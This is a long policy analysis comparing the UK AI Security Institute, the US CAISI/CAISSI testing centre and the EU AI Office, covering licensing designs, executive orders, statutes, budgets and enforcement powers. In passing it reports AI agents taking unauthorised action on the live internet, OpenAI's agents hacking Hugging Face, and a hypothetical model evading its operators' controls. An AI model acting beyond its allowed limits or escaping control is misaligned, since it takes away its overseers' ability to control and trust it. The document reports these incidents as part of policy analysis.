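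The first two thresholds differ greatly in how much they cover. A data centre at the compute threshold of 10¹⁷ operations a second would have to run at full speed for 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, to reach the 10²⁵ operations at which a model needs a training licence. The low data-centre threshold makes it harder for a developer to avoid scrutiny by spreading its training over many small sites, but it also means many more licences to process.

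AISI would struggle to staff this system. It has about a hundred technical experts and now chooses which models to test, whereas a licensing authority has to answer every application. Even with automatic approval, someone has to decide whether an application makes a model significantly more capable, which may require an evaluation. Some scientists who joined AISI for the research would probably leave if their work became casework, though others might join because their findings would have legal force.

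The merged design has two strengths. The people who discovered a danger could act on it the same day, without first convincing another organisation. AISI could also demand access to models, so it would no longer need to stay on good terms with a company to see its next model.

Conflict of interest is a more serious problem. ControlAI proposes rules that would forbid AI systems to escape their designated environments or reach outside networks. AISI's test agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in July 2026, so under these rules AISI would have had to investigate itself. A subtler conflict would arise in its ordinary work. If AISI licensed a model whose safeguards it had helped repair, it would be judging its own advice, and after an accident it would have a motive to defend the licence.

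ControlAI would also let its board make decisions that the Commons committee would reserve for politicians. The committee holds that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. A statute could combine the two views by letting ministers set the acceptable level of risk and the board translate it into technical limits.

Some of ControlAI's proposed bans would be contentious whoever enforced them. One would stop AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems, which ControlAI regards as one of the main dangers. Anthropic broadly agrees with METR that AI is already accelerating its research, so if the new regulator read the ban strictly, it would have to begin by forbidding an everyday practice at a leading company. But a government could merge testing and enforcement without adopting this ban.

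### A new regulator that draws on AISI's findings

*Guardrails for growth* is most consistent with a third design, in which AISI continues testing and a separate regulator enforces the rules. The committee attributes AISI's success to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and wants to protect both, which is easier if another body imposes the penalties. Parliament could secure AISI's access to models by requiring developers to provide them, and leave the regulator to enforce that duty.

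Keeping AISI separate from the regulator would also resolve much of the conflict of interest. The regulator could investigate an accident in AISI's laboratories, and AISI could tell Parliament if the regulator ignored a warning. A company would have to win over two bodies instead of one, although both would recruit from the same small group of specialists.

How candid developers were with AISI would depend on what it had to pass on to the regulator. Companies would be as guarded with AISI as with the regulator if it handed over everything. But if AISI could keep everything confidential, the regulator might allow a model that AISI knew to be dangerous. The law could require AISI to report serious dangers while protecting informal discussions and early results. The American aviation scheme similarly excludes accidents and crimes from its promise of confidentiality.

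The handover would take time, and AISI sometimes finishes its tests shortly before a launch. The regulator would therefore need the power to delay the launch while it considered the results. It would also need scientists who could understand them. Hiring 20 specialists from AISI would remove up to a fifth of the institute's technical staff.

A new regulator would also be slow to start. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and the first duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025, even though the regulator, Ofcom, already existed. A body that had to find its own leaders and offices would probably take longer, which is an argument for giving AISI a right of access first.

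Supporters of a new regulator differ on what it should cover. The Commons committee focuses on frontier models. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, wants an oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the entire AI supply chain. Such a regulator would deal with both biased software in a job centre and models that can attack computer networks, so it would need many more kinds of expertise than one focused on frontier models.

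### The regulators Britain already has

Britain already regulates many uses of AI. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency covers software that counts as a medical device, the Health and Safety Executive covers risks at work, and the Information Commissioner's Office covers personal data. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, the government has said in the House of Lords that AISI's findings will inform these expert regulators.

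The best reason to involve them is the Ada Lovelace Institute's objection to testing models in isolation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model leaves out a drug allergy in 1 of every 1,000 referral letters it summarises. That might look excellent in a laboratory. But a hospital that handles 50,000 letters a year would get 50 faulty summaries, and the harm would depend on whether its staff still checked the original letters, which only someone who studied the hospital could find out.

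This is an argument for more testing where people use AI. Michael Birtwistle, the Ada Lovelace Institute's associate director of law and policy, later gave evidence to the human rights inquiry. According to UK Parliament, his panel examined who should be responsible for protecting rights.

Sector regulators have the opposite weakness to AISI's. They can examine a product in its setting, but they may know little about the general model inside it. If a developer's update introduces the same fault into a clinic, a bank and a school, three regulators may each see a small local problem and miss the shared cause.

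The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI", and that the resulting gaps leave some people without redress. Its examples include profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic prisoners, and systems that flag workers for discipline without good cause. AISI would be badly placed to coordinate regulation while its mandate focuses on security. A coordinator could do much of the job without the power to stop a model, provided it could send AISI's findings to the right regulator and check that someone had acted on them.

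The same committee objected that large developers can pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though deployers often have fewer resources and are less able to prevent harm. The committee's report makes 20 recommendations, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. They would place due-diligence duties on developers as well as deployers and ban emotion inference, the use of AI to judge what people are feeling. Due diligence by developers would also help sector regulators, because a hospital could then ask its supplier for evidence about the underlying model.

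### The government's answer so far

The government's reply to the human rights report was due by 14 November but had not appeared by the 17th. Ministers normally answer Commons committee reports within two months, so a formal response to *Guardrails for growth* should come in January 2027.

Their other statements leave every design open. Narayan (2026) told Byrne on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

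Narayan (2026) came closest to a theory of regulation in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech on 12 October. The minister recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it created an inspectorate of four in 1833. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but stressed that expert institutions matter as much as laws. The history supports the importance of expert institutions, but it also counts against leaving AISI as it is, because AISI has no Act of Parliament to enforce, as the factory inspectors did.

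For now, the government has chosen to legislate through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Prime Minister's Office says the bill tightens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, and requires serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. These duties fall mainly on organisations that might be attacked, so they would not obviously require an AI developer to report that one of its agents had escaped a test.

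Burnham went a little further at the Liaison Committee on 30 November, when he suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI companies (exchange reproduced in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The Prime Minister also said that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since published principles for AI safety legislation that include a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. This support within the industry weakens the claim that any binding rule would end cooperation, though a company may welcome a general rule and still resist an order that delays its own product.

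On 3 December ministers had another chance to state a preference. In the written exchange *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), Reed asked about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model, and about proposals to let the American government temporarily halt advanced AI development. Chris Elmore, for the Foreign Office, replied that AISI had strong relationships with developers and continued to test the most capable models before deployment, but did not say whether Britain should have the power to halt one.

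## The US centre for AI testing and its changes of mandate

AISI's American counterpart is a small unit inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It started in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Congress has funded it but has not passed a law listing its duties, so the President and the Commerce Secretary can change its purpose, leaders and reporting line without Congress.

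### The AI Safety Institute, 2023 to 2025

The institute came out of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, Biden's order dealt with privacy, algorithmic discrimination and job disruption as well as innovation and competition. The Commerce Department set up the institute to do the department's share of the work, including safety tests and standards for authenticating AI-generated content.

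Much of the institute's early output was voluntary guidance for companies. *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) is a letter from SIIA, a trade association, to the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, about a draft of such guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful general models. The institute also began testing models. The wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute* lists a first budget of $10 million, agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the British institute.

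President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The institute continued to operate because the order had not created it by name, but it no longer had a sponsor in the White House. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) notes that the institute did not take part in that year's AI summit in Paris.

### From safety to standards

Axios reported on 29 May 2025 that an early draft of the press release gave the renamed body largely the same responsibilities as before, and that the planned name still included "safety". Five days later, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced a different name without the word. The unit stayed within NIST, as the agency confirmed in its notice of the change (NIST, 2025).

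The centre's technical work changed less than its name. According to SSTI, the centre would still write guidelines, help industry with voluntary standards and sign voluntary agreements with developers. It would also still test AI for abilities that threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.

The new mandate added three things:

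- The centre became industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research.
- It would compare American AI with that of "adversary" countries, and search foreign systems for back doors and hostile influence.
- It would represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

The new mandate no longer named safety as the purpose or included work on authenticating AI-generated content. Nothing in the new list addressed the concerns about privacy, discrimination and jobs in Biden's order, although those had been tasks for the whole government and never mainly for the institute.

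Lutnick had explained the thinking at an awards ceremony on 27 May. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes his promise that "we're not going to regulate it", but also reports his view that people want somewhere to ask whether a model is safe. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports an advocacy group's view that the core mission had continued under a new name.

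That is a fair description of the tests but a less fair one of their purpose, because the centre now had to help the same companies whose products it examined. The Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, and Congress split it in 1974 because the two jobs conflicted. The conflict at CAISI is milder, since the centre regulates nobody, but its instructions to oppose burdensome rules abroad give it some reason to avoid findings that would justify such rules.

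The centre's work grew nevertheless. According to Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the centre 17 tasks. By April 2026 it had six technical teams, including teams for cyber security, chemistry and biology, and the security of AI agents.

### "Super intelligence"

The centre's third name uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence in general. Researchers normally keep "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is the agency's old topic page on AI under a new title. NIST last edited the page on 30 September 2026, and the press was using the centre's new name by 12 October, so the centre's name probably changed at about that time.

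The mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats that of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". A small difference is that the centre was to work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory on standards under the 2025 version, while the current one mentions only "NIST staff". The renaming therefore added no duties. The important changes of 2026 were in what the White House asked other agencies to do, who ran the centre and whom its officials answered to.

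### Agreements with developers

Like AISI, the centre gets unreleased models only by agreement. Its two agreements from 2024 stayed in force after its first change of name. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of American and foreign rules for frontier AI, reports that by the end of June 2026 the centre had also reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. All five companies have agreed to let it assess their models' abilities and the consequences for national security before release.

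NIST also lists a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, and a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government. The memorandum provides for evaluations when agencies buy AI. This may be important because a company that wants federal customers has a commercial reason to accept a test that no law requires.

The centre can test open-weight models without an agreement with the developer. When the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, the centre could download the model, and it finished its assessment 22 days later. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the model as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its general abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its cyber abilities were similar to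 those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. These gaps are close to AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months.

The centre scores models on a common scale, where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half the tasks at some level of difficulty, a model 400 points above it solves about 91%. The assessment also covered safeguards. GLM-5.2 would help an AI agent develop cyber attacks, and it refused fewer sensitive questions about biology than the American models used for comparison. It appeared to resist manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models, but users can still remove its safeguards.

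### The executive order of June 2026

The current American framework for testing models before release began with Mythos, a model whose release Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because it could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, this led the Trump White House to consider government review of the most capable models for the first time. Kevin Hassett, the President's economic adviser, spoke of a process in which companies would release such models only "after they've been proven safe".

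The order that followed was much weaker. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier, out of concern that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, found two main differences between the May draft and the final text. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, and the final text allowed 30. The final text also added the Commerce Secretary to the list of people consulted.

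Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3 sets up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before showing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The aim is to give the people who defend critical infrastructure early access to the model. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as candidates for such help.

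The order divides the work as follows:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Design the cyber benchmark and the voluntary framework | The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
| Advise on the design | White House officials, and the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST |
| Decide which models are covered | The director of the NSA |
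| Advise on that decision | The National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the director of CISA and defence officials |
| Decide whether to take part | The developer |

The order does not name the centre. The centre's parent agency, NIST, advises on the design, but the order does not list NIST or the Commerce Department among the advisers on which models count. The centre's mandate lets it lead only unclassified evaluations, and the new benchmark is classified. The order therefore gave the central judgement to an intelligence agency, although the Commerce Department's centre already had five testing agreements.

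The threshold also concerns only cyber abilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone grow a dangerous virus would not be "covered". The centre's agreements are the obvious way to identify such a model, since the centre's mandate includes biological and chemical risks.

Section 3 of the order ends by ruling out any mandatory licence or permit for new models. The order instructs agencies and creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that declined to take part would not break any rule.

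The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. It did not publish the document, the test metrics or a starting date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). It also would not say who had seen the text, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The text was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October. By then the White House had reportedly also asked companies to hold models back from British testers.

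On the October date, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the framework a "de facto" licensing system and pointed out that outsiders did not know which models it covered. The label is hard to check because the document is secret, but the government's other powers give it some support. On 12 June, ten days after the order, officials used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Anthropic's Fable model. Companies that saw this may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test.

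### Directors and publications in 2026

In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and dismissed that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026), which cites a Commerce Department spokesperson. The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director.

In August, after the departures, members of Congress began to ask why the centre had stopped releasing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, states more broadly that the centre has stopped publishing its research.

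That is too broad. The centre released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and this was still the assessment on its home page after the autumn change of name. What seems to have stopped is the publication of such results about individual models. Guidance has continued:

- On 16 October the centre joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions.
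- On 28 October the data company Scale released DualChem, a test of chemistry risks and the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre, as described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).
- On 24 November the centre put out draft guidance on measuring "uplift", meaning how much more a person can achieve with a model than without one. The public can comment on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) until 22 February 2027.

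*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) is the most substantial of these. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator has set. The definition fits the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and include notifying the government. By October 2026 real incidents had demonstrated the risk of losing control over AI, which the centre's focus on "demonstrable" risks might have seemed to exclude in 2025.

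However, guidance on how developers should test or respond does not replace evaluations, which give the public a tester's findings. The two assessments of individual models from 2026 in NIST's listings cover Chinese products, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. So American readers can learn from their government how well a Chinese model refuses dangerous requests, but they have no comparable recent account of the American models that most of them use. Confidentiality may explain part of the gap, but AISI also handles confidential information and still publishes some results for named American models.

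### Closer to the White House

In October the centre's chain of command also began to change. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, around the time of the short-lived April appointment.

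A month later, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement. Two former officials told the AP that people at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources and leave unclear how far the change has gone.

Critics see a loss of independence and worry that politics could influence decisions about cyber security and biological weapons, and that the White House could have findings softened to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the public needed nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such posts. The gap in published evaluations strengthens these concerns, because outsiders cannot tell whether unpublished reports have been altered.

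Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information, the news site that first reported the plan, that poor coordination with the Commerce Department prompted the change. The June order supports this reading. The NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser, a post Kratsios also holds, before deciding which models are covered. Testers who report to those two people have a way to influence the decision, which they did not have through the Commerce Department.

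Both readings can be true, since the centre's staff may have more say in private while the public learns less. The centre's earlier independence was also limited, because a cabinet secretary had already been able to rewrite its mandate with a press release. It did have some distance from daily politics as part of a technical agency that had long published drafts and invited comments. The centre gave up part of that distance, and by early November it had received neither a permanent director nor a larger budget in return.

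### Ten million dollars and a bill

Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. That is about an eighth of what AISI receives and, according to the wiki, the same as the centre's first budget. Assuming a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Meanwhile, the number of developers that have agreements with the centre rose from two to five. OpenAI has asked policymakers for more money and support for the centre, perhaps because a developer that works with governments in many countries would prefer one competent tester at home.

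On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to put the centre into law. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill, by the Republican Jay Obernolte, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in total, and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Authorisation sets a ceiling or target, and Congress has to appropriate the money separately each year.

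Obernolte called the bill's figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. A second amendment would have removed a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Obernolte withdrew both, conceding that nobody yet knew how much money or how many experts the centre needed. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, also favoured more money but did not want the question to endanger the bill. He promised to work on the figure before the bill went further.

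After the committee's approval, the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate and be signed by the President. If it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Codification may also become part of a harder negotiation, because Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have drafted a wider framework that would combine a statute for the centre with safety provisions for frontier models and override many state AI laws.

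State laws impose binding duties that federal law does not. California and New York require large developers to publish their safety plans, and CSIS notes that a law recently approved in Illinois also requires them to use outside evaluators. A supporter of strict rules might therefore reasonably oppose a deal that made the federal centre permanent but removed those duties.

### What a statute would protect

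Executive discretion has benefited the centre in some ways. The centre could sign agreements with three more developers within weeks of the Mythos release, while Congress would have needed months at best to create a new legal duty to test. The June 2025 change also kept the staff, the agreements and most of the technical work in place when the administration could have closed the unit.

Because of the same discretion, the administration did not need Congress's consent to remove a director within days, stop releasing evaluations or change whom the centre reported to. Members of Congress could ask why the reports had stopped, but no law required the centre to publish them. A statute could fix a director's term, require the centre to publish results and limit who may direct the testers. It would have to do so explicitly, because a law that only established and funded the centre would leave most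 of these decisions to the administration.

AISI also has no statute and has been through similar upheavals, but it has kept publishing, on a much larger budget. So the lack of a statute does not by itself weaken an institute as long as the government of the day supports it. A legal foundation would have protected the American centre when it lost its original sponsor after 14 months.

A statute would not necessarily give the centre access to the models it wants to test. The Associated Press compares the centre with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. That agency can buy the cars it wants to test, but the centre needs a company's permission to see a closed model before release. Roll Call mentions no provision of Obernolte's bill that would change this.

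## The EU AI Office: a regulator that also tests models

The European Union's AI Office is the main example of a body that both tests advanced AI and enforces the law on it. Unlike the American centre, it can demand access to general-purpose models on the European market. It has had this power since 2 August 2026, and a company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

### Its place in the Commission

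Article 3(47) of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, defines the Office as a "function" of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and any mention of the Office in the Act means the Commission. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current wording. The Office's staff work in Directorate A of DG CONNECT, the department for digital policy, according to a recruitment notice from the European Commission (2026). The department's commissioner is Henna Virkkunen.

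Unlike the British and American institutes, the Office has duties set by legislation. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the Office. A new commissioner could reorganise the Office but could not drop those duties without a change in the law.

The Act requires less independence of the AI Office than of national AI authorities, which must act independently and without bias under Article 70. The Office is part of the European Commission, a political executive that also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the companies the Office supervises are based.

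Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers as chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber attacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. This list is broader than AISI's present mandate, mainly because it includes fundamental rights.

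### Powers over general-purpose models

| Power | Article | What the Commission can demand | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 91 | Documentation, and anything else needed to check compliance | The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Evaluation | 92 | Access to the model, including its source code | The information is insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk |
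| Measures | 93 | Compliance, reduction of a risk, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | The measure must be "necessary and appropriate" |
| Fines | 101 | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

The Act calls the first three of these "requests", but Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring any of them. The 3% limit exceeds €15 million once a company's turnover passes €500 million. A hypothetical company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

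The Office has stronger enforcement powers over AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, than over the models inside them. Amendments in July 2026 let it inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover when a company that makes both the model and the system resists an investigation. Fines for banned practices, such as harmful manipulation, can reach 7% of annual turnover or €35 million. The articles on models do not give the Office a right to enter premises.

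The Office's powers are also limited before a company places a model on the market, because Article 2(8) excludes earlier research, testing and development from the Act. A company that realises its next model will belong to the most advanced class has to tell the Commission, so the Office hears of it early. But the Act gives the Office no general power to approve a model before launch, and it is unclear whether the Office can demand access to a model that is unreleased or used only internally. AISI may therefore see more of these models through agreements with companies than the Office can by law.

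### From an alert to a binding measure

Suppose that independent scientists suspect a model on sale in Europe of evading its operators' controls. The procedure could run as follows:

1. **The scientific panel votes on an alert.** A "qualified alert" needs a simple majority of the panel's members, under the European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). With 60 members, that is 31 votes. The European Commission's *Article 90* requires the alert to give the facts, the reasons and a contact at the company.
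2. **The Office gathers information.** It informs the AI Board, on which each member state has one representative. It can then open a "structured dialogue" with the company and request documents under Article 91.
3. **The Office evaluates the model.** It must consult the Board first. The request for access has to set a deadline and mention the possible fines, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. The Commission can appoint outside experts, including panel members, to run the tests.
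4. **The Commission requires a measure.** It can require the company to reduce the risk if the evaluation raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict or recall the model. If the company offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding.
5. **The Commission fines a company that does not comply.** It must first share its preliminary findings and hear the company. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

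The Office can also start an investigation without an alert, and an alert does not oblige it to act. The Board has no veto. The evaluators and enforcers work in the same directorate, so the Office avoids the handover that would slow a separate British regulator. But Articles 90 to 93 set no deadlines for the Office, so its speed in an urgent case will depend on how fast its staff can work.

The drawback of this arrangement is that the officials who run a test also help decide what to do about the result, and the main outside check is review by judges afterwards. The case for separating tester and regulator applies here too. The Office is also responsible for assessing certain high-risk systems before they go on the market and for policing them later, although it must delegate the assessments to notified bodies, the organisations that check products against EU rules.

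### The scientific panel

Article 68 sets three conditions for panel members: scientific or technical expertise in AI, independence from every provider of AI systems or models, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. Members must publish their interests and may not take instructions from anyone. The European Commission (2025) invited applications for the panel, which would also help develop evaluation methods and advise on which models carry systemic risk.

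The 60 members serve renewable terms of 24 months, and most work in universities. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists their fields, which include model evaluation, cyber attacks, developers' own security and the measurement of computing power. The Commission allowed at most three nationals of any country and considered gender balance. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair.

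The panel is well suited to judging frontier models. But the law requires its members to have expertise in AI, so a specialist in workplace injuries or patient safety would not qualify on that experience alone.

The rule on independence requires panel members to be independent of AI companies, but not of the Office. The Office appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its Lead Scientific Adviser, and he is also listed as a panel member. So a person who advises the Office on its tests can vote on whether to send it an alert. Panel members may also carry out the evaluation that their own alert prompted. They bring knowledge of the case to the tests, but a company could reasonably ask for at least one tester who had not voted for the alert.

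### What changed on 2 August 2026

The obligations on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Providers of models that were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The new powers took effect less than two weeks after news that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post and called on the Office to use its powers more actively. OpenAI did notify the EU under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Benifei's complaint therefore seems to concern who found out first and whether a regulator should wait to be told.

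The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, writes Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the questions covered cyber security, safety and copyright, but she did not name the companies. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

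The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules on AI systems, a company may decline a "simple request", though it can be fined for a misleading answer. Under Article 91, which covers models, the provider "shall supply" the information, with no exception for simple requests. Virkkunen had also said that requests would become mandatory in August, so the companies would have been unwise to treat the letters as optional.

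The Commission then took a firmer tone. On 1 September Virkkunen wrote that the Commission was ready to take every step necessary to make companies comply (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026). Ten days later spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

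On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on the loss of control of models, the monitoring of their reasoning and AI that improves itself. The Commission has confirmed that it has used the first power, over information, and has publicly threatened to use the strongest, but it has not announced a recall.

### The dates that moved

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, left the start of enforcement for general-purpose models unchanged but postponed other rules:

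| Rules | Earlier date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or that generate sexually explicit content showing people without their consent. These bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

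Europe therefore began enforcing its rules for developers 16 months before its rules for many risky uses take effect. British ministers, by contrast, have preferred to regulate mostly at the point of use. The Office can already ask a developer how it controls a model, but an employer who uses a system built on that model to reject job applicants does not have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements until December 2027.

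### The code of practice

The Act describes developers' duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into more detailed commitments in three chapters: transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk.

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the duties apply to them either way. A company that signs can demonstrate compliance by following the code, and other companies must demonstrate it in another way. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

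Most of the relevant providers have signed the code on models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In summer 2025 the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A separate code on labelling AI-generated content has more than 180 signatories, but that number does not measure support for the code on models.

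The Office calls its technical talks with providers its "first tool of choice" and intends to use its formal powers when those talks are not enough. It therefore begins much as AISI does, by talking to the company, but the company knows that the Office, unlike AISI, has formal powers to fall back on.

### Who supervises which system

National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale follow EU rules, enforce most of the Act's requirements for AI systems. Each member state must have at least one. The Omnibus gave the Office exclusive responsibility for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes this clarification as a central part of the reform. The division looks like this in practice:

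| Example | Usual supervisor |
|---|---|
| A developer's own chatbot, built on its own model | AI Office |
| A recruitment tool that a software firm builds on another company's model | National market surveillance authority |
| High-risk AI in a lift, toy or medical device | The national authority for that product |
| High-risk AI that a bank uses for lending | National financial supervisor |
| An AI system used by an EU institution | European Data Protection Supervisor |

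The third row applies even if the same company made the model and the product. This keeps product-safety and medical-device regulators in charge of products they already know. Medical device manufacturers also report most kinds of serious incident under device law, and the AI Act additionally requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

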